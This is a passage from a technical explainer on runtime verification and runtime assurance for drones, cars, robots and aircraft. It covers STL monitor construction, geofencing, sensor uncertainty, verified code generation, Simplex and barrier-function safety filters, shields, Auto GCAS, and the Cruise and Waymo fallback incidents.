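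Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that every drafted specification has correct syntax, has matching types, can be satisfied and is linked to the original requirement, then comparing it with the system's actual behaviour. Suppose the requirement is "the arm must stop if a worker comes within 1.3 metres", and the model drafts "whenever the distance is below 1.3 metres, the arm eventually stops". This formula passes the first four checks, but it has no deadline, so a monitor could never report a violation.

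An engineer can catch this mistake by running the formula on a few short traces with known verdicts. In one, a worker stands half a metre from an arm that keeps moving for ten seconds. The monitor should report a violation, but with the drafted formula it reports "undecided".

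## Building a monitor and checking that it is correct

A correct formula still has to become a program that can run on a small computer for as long as the machine operates. Monitoring tools translate the formula into a program that stores a short summary of the past and updates it whenever a sample arrives, because rereading the whole trace each time would make the program slower and slower.

### From formula to program

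Rules about the past are the easiest to translate. Suppose a robot arm must not move if a worker has come within 1.3 metres and nobody has pressed the restart button since. The monitor has to store only one yes-or-no value, "locked", and update it at every sample:

locked now = (worker within 1.3 m now) or (locked before, and nobody pressing restart now)

If the arm moves while "locked" is true, the monitor reports a violation. A real rule would also allow the arm half a second to stop. Unlike the version with "until", this one doesn't require the worker ever to leave, so a long repair isn't a violation.

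This is the update rule for the operator "since". The rules for "at least once so far" and "always so far" are shorter. Each such operator adds one stored value and one update per sample, so the monitor uses the same memory and time per sample after a year of operation as after a minute.

Operators with a time window need more memory. To check that the gap to the car in front was at least 43.2 metres throughout the last three seconds, a monitor has to find the smallest gap in that window. It can save work by deleting every stored reading that can no longer become the smallest, so that the oldest one left is always the minimum. With the gaps from the earlier example (50, 47, 44, 42, 41 and 45 metres), each reading from 47 to 41 replaces the one before it, which was larger and would leave the window sooner. The monitor keeps both the 41 and the 45, because the 45 may become the smallest once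 the 41 is too old.

Each reading enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample doesn't depend on the length of the window. *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* presents an algorithm that tracks both the minimum and the maximum within that limit on average. A single sample can still take longer, because one very low reading may require deleting a whole window of others. An engineer with a hard deadline has to allow for this worst case.

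A monitor has to wait for later steps before it can judge a formula about the future. In *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026) compile STL formulas into small programs that run in step with the controller. One of their cruise-control formulas can depend on up to ten future steps, though the monitor could report "true" at step seven. A tool can calculate this maximum from the time windows in the formula, then use it to work out how much memory the monitor will need. Only an "always" around the whole formula may have no time limit, because the monitor starts the same check again at every step.

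In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) measured a monitor's processing time on a laptop. A formula with two nested time windows, 1,000 and 100 seconds long, took 0.3 microseconds per sample. When the monitor also had to return the range of margins still possible, it took 469 microseconds, because it could delete far fewer stored values. In this mode, an "until" formula with a 1,000-second window took 2.7 milliseconds, longer than the 2 milliseconds between commands in the racing drone.

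### Automata and stream languages

The "locked" rule is also an automaton, a set of states with events that lead from one to another. An automaton monitor stores its current state and looks up the next one in a table, which takes very little hardware. In *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023), such monitors averaged 0.13 milliseconds per event on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, and each used at most 1,136 bytes of memory. But an automaton handles only yes-or-no conditions, so another program has to calculate distances and averages first.

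Stream languages make these calculations part of the rule. The engineer writes equations that define new streams of values from sensor readings and earlier values of other streams. For example, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) gives a rule to check that a drone is making progress. Once a second, a timer resets to zero if the drone has been within five metres of its next waypoint, and otherwise goes up by one. The monitor raises an alarm when the timer passes 30.

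| Tool | What the engineer writes | What runs on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | States and the events that change them | One table lookup per event |
| R2U2 | Temporal-logic formulas with windows in whole time steps | An evaluator in software or on a programmable chip |
| Lola | Equations between streams that advance together | A program that solves the equations at each step |
| RTLola | Lola equations with clock rates and sliding time windows | An interpreter, or a circuit on a programmable chip |
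| Copilot | Stream equations in the programming language Haskell | C code with a fixed amount of memory |

R2U2 is the closest of these to STL. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) gives a computer-checked account of one method for evaluating formulas in MLTL, R2U2's logic. After each event, the method rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied. Stream equations can express much more but are easier to get wrong. For instance, the formula for the slope of a flight path divides by zero when two successive positions have the same x-coordinate. Schirmer found that handling such cases made the specification much longer and harder to read.

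### A geofence for a drone

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Schirmer wrote a geofence monitor in RTLola at the German Aerospace Center. Whenever a new position arrives, the monitor checks whether the line from the previous position to the new one crosses any side of the permitted area. Suppose a drone moves from (4, 4) to (6, 5), in metres, and one side of the area runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The two lines meet at about (5.3, 4.7), 1.5 metres from the drone's previous position. The drone has flown 2.2 metres in that direction, so it has crossed the boundary.

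The alarm has to come early enough for the drone to turn before it reaches the boundary. For example, a small fixed-wing drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s might take one second to react and then bank at 30 degrees, which gives a turning radius of v²/(g × tan 30°), or 71 metres. In still air it needs 91 metres, 20 to react and 71 to turn. With a moderate breeze of 6.3 m/s behind it, it needs about 135 metres, because the wind carries it towards the boundary for the 7.7 seconds until it starts to move away. The true distance is longer because the drone takes time to roll into the turn and its GPS position may be wrong by several metres.

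Schirmer tested such distances in simulation for cargo drones carrying up to a tonne. If one of these drones leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight, and the drone has to come down within a buffer zone. The buffer was 400 metres for two designs with parachutes and 1,200 metres for the third, a gyrocopter that descends slowly on a freely spinning rotor. The simulations covered winds of up to 12.4 m/s, three altitudes, and approaches in a straight line or a turn. The parachute designs always landed inside the buffer, but in strong wind a few gyrocopter flights ended beyond it. The rule and the code could both be correct in such a case, because the mistake was in the assumed distance.

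Widening a buffer isn't always possible. In one of Schirmer's planning examples, increasing it from 170 to 250 metres split the permitted area into separate pieces, leaving no route to the destination.

In a real test flight, the monitor checked a different pair of rules. The drone had to stay within ten metres of its planned path and come within five metres of each of ten waypoints in time. It stayed close enough to the path for the whole mission, so a monitor with only the first rule would have found no problem. But the timer showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came within five metres of the last.

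### Estimating the chance of a crossing

A fixed buffer must be wide enough for the worst wind and highest speed, even on a calm day. A predictive monitor uses the drone's current motion instead. The simplest kind, as in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), estimates the distance and time to the boundary. These estimates aren't enough for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in an emergency. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2021) presents a formally verified algorithm that predicts violations for such aircraft and selects a safe manoeuvre.

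Yoon, Chou and colleagues added probabilities in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*. Their model predicts a drone's position 0.4 seconds ahead from its position, speed and acceleration. It corrects the prediction using its last four errors, which come partly from wind, and treats the remaining error as random. Repeating this step 30 times gives a forecast for the next 12 seconds.

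The monitor calculates the highest probability of being inside the boundary that any permitted commands could achieve. It doesn't predict the autopilot's commands, which are unknown in advance and may come from a neural network. Suppose the drone is 55 metres from the boundary, approaching at 15 m/s, and can slow down by at most 2 m/s every second. Even with full braking, it will have travelled 56.2 metres after 7.6 seconds. If the random error at that point has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the drone has about a 34% chance of being inside the boundary.

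A monitor that checked only the position ten seconds ahead would miss this, because by then the same commands would have brought the drone back to 50 metres. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by running a separate monitor for each of the 30 steps. The method can still miss a crossing if the drone could turn back but its autopilot doesn't.

They tested it on recordings from a flight in Colorado, drawing 250 random boundaries across the data afterwards. The monitors missed fewer than 1% of crossings, and the false-alarm rate was below 0.3%. These are good results, but all 250 boundaries were drawn on the same data, which covers less than an hour of flying in an average wind of about 3 m/s, and the model learned from an earlier part of the same flight. As *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2023) points out, the guarantees of predictive monitors generally depend on conditions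 in operation matching those during design, so a model fitted on a calm day may be badly wrong in a gale.

### Missing, late and noisy samples

If the GPS receiver stops sending positions, a monitor that keeps using the last one will keep reporting that the drone is inside its boundary. A sound monitor has to account for everywhere the drone could have gone. Suppose the drone's last known position was 60 metres inside the boundary and its top speed is 20 m/s. After two seconds without data it is still at least 20 metres inside, but after three it may have reached the boundary, and the verdict must change to "undecided". The monitor therefore has to track the age of its data. The GPS checks in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) include the age of the last correction and the number of satellites.

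When a sample is late, the monitor can wait for it, which leaves less warning time, or give a provisional verdict and revise it. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) compares a dozen methods for incomplete traces. Some methods consider every value that a missing sample could have had, and report "true" or "false" only if all of those values lead to the same verdict. Others return a probability, or fill the gap and return a single verdict. Engineers need to know which kind of method a tool uses, because a "true" based on a filled gap may be wrong.

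Sensor noise can also leave the monitor undecided. Suppose the gap to the car in front must be at least 43 metres and the sensor reads 44 metres, with an error of up to 2 metres either way. The true gap is between 42 and 46 metres, which could satisfy or violate the rule, so the monitor must report "undecided". It can report "true" only for readings of at least 45 metres and "false" only for readings below 41. Unlike an "undecided" caused by an open time window, this one may never be resolved, because later readings measure the gap at a different moment.

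Calculating with intervals such as [42, 46] instead of single numbers is a sound way to handle noise, but it is often too cautious. Suppose the sensor reads 44 metres and then 42, and both readings are wrong by the same amount, up to 2 metres. The gap has shrunk by exactly 2 metres, whatever the error is. Interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated, so it gives a range from a 6-metre decrease to a 2-metre increase. The interval bound on the small neural network was too wide for the same reason.

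Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, instead give each error a symbol, so that a shared error cancels out. Together, the symbols describe a zonotope, a symmetric shape that contains every possible combination of the true values. Random noise adds a new symbol with every sample, so memory use would keep growing while the monitor ran. When there are too many symbols, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that needs fewer. The larger shape still contains all the possible values, so the verdict stays sound, but more readings come out undecided. In simulations of a factory robot, the best zonotope method had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for a method that reverted to plain intervals. All the methods took less than 0.1 milliseconds per sample.

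A machine can't act on "undecided", so someone has to choose when it counts as an alarm. Finkbeiner and colleagues let the engineer set what share of the range must lie beyond the limit to trigger one. For 44 ± 2 metres and a limit of 43, that share is a quarter. They prove that with a threshold of one half, the monitor raises the same alarms with simplified zonotopes as it would with the exact ranges. But at this threshold the monitor only compares the middle of the range with the limit, so it would accept the reading of 44 metres even though the true gap may be 42. For a safety rule, the monitor should raise an alarm if any part of the range lies beyond the limit, even though this causes more false alarms.

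All of these methods assume that the stated error limit holds. Errors can exceed this limit when a GPS signal bounces off a building or an attacker interferes. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) simulates an attacker who alters some of a drone's position readings. When a monitor based its predictions only on trusted readings, its calculated bounds contained the reference value in at least 99% of cases. In the hardest test, using the altered readings in the predictions reduced this share to 53%.

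### Checking the specification and the code

A monitor's specification can contradict itself, especially when it has many rules. Schirmer's approach lets engineers add statements such as "the monitor never calls for the parachute and a climb at the same time", and a tool then tries to prove them. The tool found errors in specifications based on interviews with aviation experts.

The program may also differ from its specification. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool called CopilotVerifier that compares a Copilot specification with the C code generated from it. The tool first proves that the two start in matching states. It then proves that if they are in matching states and receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and move to matching states again. By induction, they raise the same alarms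 for every sequence of inputs. Computer scientists call this kind of matching a bisimulation.

One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. The C program stores them in a five-place list and overwrites the oldest each time. The tool had to prove 5 facts about the starting values and 44 about a single step. Of the 44, 10 concern the stored temperatures, 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside the list, and 4 compare the alarms.

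CopilotVerifier also found bugs in Copilot. One bug made the generated code give the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors checked this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof depends on other software being correct, including the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions. For arithmetic with decimals, the proof normally shows only that the specification and the code perform the same operations in the same order. It doesn't rule out a rounding error that makes a drone appear to be on the wrong side of a boundary, because the same error would occur in both.

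### Deadlines and shared faults

Engineers must plan for the monitor's longest possible computing time. A drone flying at 26 m/s travels 2.6 metres for every tenth of a second of delay. Schirmer favours RTLola partly because a tool can turn the specification into a circuit, whose longest possible delay depends only on its depth. For the Langley drones, Scott and colleagues supported the limits on time and memory with randomised tests and measurements, but the monitor may sometimes take longer than it did in testing.

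Even a fast and proven monitor is no help if it fails together with the machine it monitors. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues warn that geofences in commercial drones usually share the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so when the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. They cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US helicopter that stopped responding to commands in 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

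NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit with its own positioning equipment. A second GPS receiver would protect against a broken receiver, but not against buildings that block or reflect the satellite signals, so Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, also tested the unit with a system that uses transmitters on the ground. Safeguard checks the boundary with two different algorithms, which its developers verified formally, and has a separate connection for ending the flight. Some shared faults can remain. Both algorithms use the same map, so a corner entered in the wrong place causes errors in both. Safeguard's developers follow aviation standards for map data for this reason. An assessor should also check whether the monitor shares a battery with the autopilot.

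### Measuring false alarms, missed alarms and lead time

| Measure | Definition | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm | Run the monitor on traces without a violation |
| Missed-alarm rate | Share of violations with no alarm beforehand | Run it on recorded or simulated violations |
| Lead time | Time from the first alarm to the violation | Record it for every violation, including the shortest |

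The error rates depend on how testers count undecided cases. Yoon and Chou give a small table of collision forecasts in *Run-time Assurance for UAVs using Stochastic Modeling and Reachability Analysis*. Of every 100 safe cases, the monitor predicted 94 as safe and 5 as collisions, and left one undecided. Of every 100 real collisions, it predicted 94 and left 6 undecided. If undecided cases count as alarms, the monitor missed no collisions and gave false alarms in 6% of safe cases. Otherwise, it missed 6% of collisions and gave false alarms in 5% of safe cases.

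When collisions are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one case in 1,000 is a real collision, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 50 false alarms for each real collision. An operator who sees that many will probably start to ignore the alarms. Testers should therefore also report false alarms per hour of operation.

Lead time must be long enough for the machine to respond. The fixed-wing drone in the breeze approaches the boundary at 26.3 m/s and needs about 135 metres to turn away, so it needs a lead time of about 5.1 seconds. An alarm four seconds before the crossing should count as a miss. The average lead time can hide such late alarms.

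Testers also have to keep the monitor from acting while they measure it. If an alarm makes the drone turn back, nobody can tell whether it would have crossed the boundary otherwise. Testers can record the alarms without acting on them during ordinary flights or, like Yoon and colleagues, draw boundaries across recorded flights. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the missed-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent violations without a miss. Recordings from one flight are unlikely to contain that many, and ending hundreds of real flights would be impractical, as Young and colleagues note. Most of the violations will therefore come from simulation, where the measured rate is only as reliable as the simulated wind and sensor errors.

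## Giving the monitor a safe action to take

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the machine can still avoid the violation. Engineers therefore connect the monitor to a mechanism that replaces or corrects an unsafe command before the machine carries it out. This is called runtime assurance, and it depends on finding the last moment when a safe action is still available.

### A car approaching a wall

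Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, and the rule is that it must not hit it. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that currently obey the rule the constraint set. Here it contains every state in which the car hasn't reached the wall. But in some of these states, the car will crash whatever its controller does. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, will hit it at about 10 m/s even if it brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s².

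As in the following-distance rule, a car braking at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The safe set contains the states from which the car can still obey the rule for all future time, which are those where

distance to the wall ≥ v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the alarm comes when the car is 18 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at 3 m/s.

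The monitor has to act a little earlier than this, because the controller issues commands at intervals. Suppose it issues one every 0.1 seconds and may accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². If it commands maximum acceleration, the car travels 1.5 metres before the next command and reaches 15.3 m/s, from which it needs another 19.5 metres to stop. The monitor can approve that command only if the car is at least 21 metres from the wall.

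Like the following distance, the limit increases on ice. It also depends on which emergency manoeuvre the engineers have chosen. If the emergency controller brakes at only 3 m/s², the limit is 37.5 metres, even though the brakes are capable of more.

For a machine with a dozen variables, engineers often can't find a formula for the safe set, or they find one that covers only a small part of it. Instead, they can have the computer simulate the emergency manoeuvre from the current state. The current state is safe if the simulated machine never breaks the rule and ends in a state where it can safely stay, such as at rest. This takes only one short simulation, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

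### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to use a safe set. It has a main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, a simpler backup controller, a monitor and a switch. At every control step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the rule holds throughout the step and the predicted state is in the backup controller's safe set, the switch passes the command on.
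4. Otherwise, the switch passes on the backup controller's command.

Suppose the car is 21.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, and a faulty main controller keeps commanding full acceleration. The monitor approves the first command because the car would then be 19.99 metres away at 15.3 m/s and would need 19.51 metres to stop. After a second command, the car would be 18.44 metres away and would need 20.28 metres, so the monitor rejects that command. The backup controller brakes instead, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall.

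The guarantee follows by induction over control steps. The car starts in the safe set. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the command leads to a safe state and approved it, or the backup controller is in charge, and by definition its commands never take the car out of the safe set. So if the car is in the safe set at one step, it is still there at the next, and therefore at every later step.

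The argument doesn't assume anything about the main controller. This makes runtime assurance especially attractive for learned components, because developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as the vehicle, the backup controller and the monitor stay the same. The proof does assume that the measured state is right, that the model predicts the vehicle's motion accurately enough, that the brakes work and that the monitor finishes its check in time.

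Engineers also have to prove that the backup controller is safe and find a switching condition that a small computer can check. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the condition automatically from a function that is positive only where the backup controller can keep the system safe. For the car, that function can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus v²/(2b). The method estimates the function's value one step ahead, subtracts an upper bound on the error, and switches to the backup controller if the result is zero or less. At 15 m/s with full acceleration, the spare distance shrinks by an estimated 2.25 metres in one step, with an error of at most 0.02 metres. This gives the same switching distance of 21 metres, without any simulation on board. The paper applies the method to voltage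 control in a small electricity grid.

### Checking the plan instead of the backup controller

Proving a backup controller safe is often too hard, especially if it has to do more than brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. At every step, the backup controller must propose a complete plan that starts with the main controller's command. For the car, the plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stopped". The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if it obeys the rule throughout and ends in a permanently safe state.

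If the monitor accepts the plan, the car carries out the plan's first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the car carries out the next command of the last plan that passed. The induction is now over stored plans. The first stored plan is safe, and only a safe plan can replace a stored one, so a safe plan is always available. The system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong or fail to produce a command.

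A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the machine would never do any useful work. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller stays in charge the whole time if it never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

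They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters. The aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle, and the main controller sent each one straight to the opposite side, so that they would all collide in the middle. They used the early ACAS Xu networks as the backup controller. These networks were designed for encounters with one other aircraft, and there was no reason to trust them with more. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, compared with the 500 feet usually used to define a near mid-air collision.

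| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The result for four aircraft shows the benefit of transparency. The networks alone also kept the aircraft apart, but sent them on far wider detours than necessary.

The 15-aircraft result is impressive because the simulation had 240 variables, but a half-foot margin is acceptable only when the monitor's model matches the aircraft exactly, as it did here. The checks may also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, checking a 30-second plan would take about eight seconds, but the aircraft needed a new decision every two seconds. A late check isn't dangerous in this design, but if checks are usually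 late, the aircraft will follow old plans most of the time.

A verified backup controller is therefore the better choice for a machine with a small computer and a simple emergency manoeuvre. The black-box version suits machines whose emergency plans are too complicated to verify in advance and whose computers are fast enough to check them.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. The car may go from accelerating to braking as hard as it can within a tenth of a second. A control barrier function lets the system intervene gradually by changing each command only as much as necessary to keep the car safe.

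For the car, let h be the spare distance from before, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall. If the car accelerates at a rate u (negative when braking), h shrinks at v(1 + u/b) metres per second, because the car gets closer to the wall while its stopping distance changes. The filter requires this rate to be no more than αh, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration allowed:

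u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

When the spare distance is large, the limit is high and the filter does nothing. When h reaches zero, the limit is −b, which is full braking, and h can't fall any further. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command to choose.

The table shows the result for a car at 15 m/s whose main controller commands 3 m/s², with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second.

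| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Filter's command | Simplex's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 26.25 m | 3 m/s² (unchanged) | 3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 | 3 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | −3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

Passengers would prefer the filter, but it intervenes at about 41 metres, while Simplex intervenes only at 21. With α = 5, the filter would wait until 23 metres and then brake more abruptly. The proof also assumes that the filter recalculates the command continuously, so a controller with 0.1-second steps needs some extra margin.

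When there are several rules, the filter looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies all of them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a laboratory called the Robotarium, where people anywhere can submit code to control a group of small robots. Nobody could verify all that code in advance, so such a filter prevents the robots from colliding and otherwise leaves the commands unchanged.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) are more critical. They point out that constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is still an open problem, that rules can conflict and leave no permitted command, and that the search may not finish in time. They also say that filters cause chatter (rapid switching of commands near the boundary), whereas Hobbs and colleagues claim that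 filters eliminate it.

The wall example suggests that both are partly right. At 15 m/s, an error of 10 centimetres in the measured distance changes the filter's limit by only 0.04 m/s², but can make a Simplex switch jump from full acceleration to full braking. However, the filter's formula divides by the speed, so at 0.5 m/s the same error changes the limit by 1.2 m/s², and a noisy sensor could make the car jerk.

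### Shields for systems that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it can learn to avoid a dangerous action only by trying it. A shield prevents the program from taking dangerous actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shielding methods, most of which treat the machine and its surroundings as a game with a finite number of states.

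The computer starts with a list of the states that break the rule. It then adds every state in which, whatever the machine does, its surroundings could respond in a way that leads to a state already on the list, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The states not on the list are the safe set, and the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the machine inside it. A "pre-shield" offers the learning program only the permitted actions, while a "post-shield" lets it choose freely and replaces any dangerous choice.

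The calculation quickly becomes too large, since ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that analyses only the next few steps during operation, but it has no limit on its computing time and suits only machines that can safely wait. When chance plays a role, a shield may have to permit any action whose probability of staying safe is above a threshold. Small risks can then add up if the program takes one at every step.

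A shield may also leave the network dependent on it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained networks to balance a pole in two ways. In one, a backup controller replaced each dangerous action and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the dangerous action and the training run ended safely. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on replacements proposed a dangerous action every time, while those trained with penalties never did. Balancing a pole is a simple task, but the result suggests that developers should record both what the network proposed and what the machine did, and train on both.

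### Auto GCAS

The best-known runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system is a Simplex architecture with the pilot as the main controller. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the ground from a stored map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control once the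 aircraft is clear. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and that pilots already knew from training, rather than computing the best escape for each situation.

On 5 May 2016 (the date given by Air & Space Forces Magazine), a student pilot fainted over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 then dived at more than 400 knots, falling from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, called "recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, it would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds.

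Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page has a date, so one count may be older. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. The rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but confirming the 98% would also require the number of crashes that it should have prevented and didn't.

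Preventing collisions came third in the developers' order of priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false activation.

To avoid this, the developers had to define when an activation is a nuisance. They measured how much longer the system could have waited and still recovered without touching the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the pilots' ratings that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds to spare wouldn't bother an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. The system must therefore act within those last 1.5 seconds, which leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path.

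Pilots can choose smaller safety margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. It also doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a system it relies on has failed. If it activated with a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. However, the pilot flies without protection in all these cases.

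### Which actions are safe for which machines

The induction argument works only if the emergency manoeuvre ends in a state where the machine can stay. Such a state is easy to find for some machines.

| Machine | Usual fallback | When it may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Stop where it is | It is pressing a person against something, or holding a load it could drop |
| Car | Steer to the roadside and stop | There is no free space, or someone is in the way |
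| Multi-rotor drone | Hover, then land | The battery is nearly empty, or there are people below |
| Fixed-wing drone | Fly in circles until a person intervenes | Fuel runs out, or another aircraft crosses the circle |

Unlike a parked car, a hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs down. The engineer therefore has to include the remaining charge in the drone's state, as Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in a spacecraft's state, and require enough charge for the landing. As a result, the drone must leave for its landing site before anything seems wrong.

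Two fallbacks can also conflict. For example, a drone may be able to avoid the ground only by climbing or turning across its geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the drone may cross the geofence. A single system that considers both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build and is harder to verify.

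### When the fallback caused the problem

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

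In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said the taxi's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and that it responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. The recall changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after a similar crash.

Mehmood and colleagues give steering to the roadside and stopping as their example of a safe plan for a car. This is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or under it. A monitor that relied on the same software as the car would have approved the manoeuvre, because the software's model of the scene didn't include a person under the car. A fallback needs its own safety analysis, and "stay stopped" should be one of the options.

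Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without such a crash. Developers are more likely to find a fault like this by checking the fallback's assumptions one at a time.

The second case disrupted traffic but injured no one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at or near dark junctions and blocked the traffic behind them, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation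 at once that the answers came late.

Waiting for an answer is reasonable for one car, but a single event triggered the same fallback across the fleet, and all the cars depended on the same group of people. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes half a minute. Fifty workers are just enough to keep up. If the cars send three times as many questions, the backlog grows by 200 questions every minute. A safety analysis of one car would not reveal this, so developers also need to simulate the fallback for the whole fleet, including the effect on fire engines and ambulances behind the stopped cars.

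### Returning control

After a recovery, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. The simplest is to do so as soon as the monitor would approve the main controller's next command. In the wall example, the backup controller would brake from 15.3 to 2.7 m/s, the faulty main controller would accelerate for a tenth of a second, and the backup controller would brake again. The car would remain safe, but such switching is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the machinery.

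Phan and colleagues propose two remedies. The system can simulate the main controller some time ahead and return control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the machine is far enough from the boundary. Damare and colleagues require the spare distance to be large enough to last several steps at its current rate of change. None of these rules affects the proof of safety, because the monitor still checks every command after the main controller takes over.

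Engineers can also require a person to approve the return. This is sensible when the switch may indicate a fault in the main controller, but a fleet then needs enough people to respond, as Waymo's experience shows.

### Intervening less often

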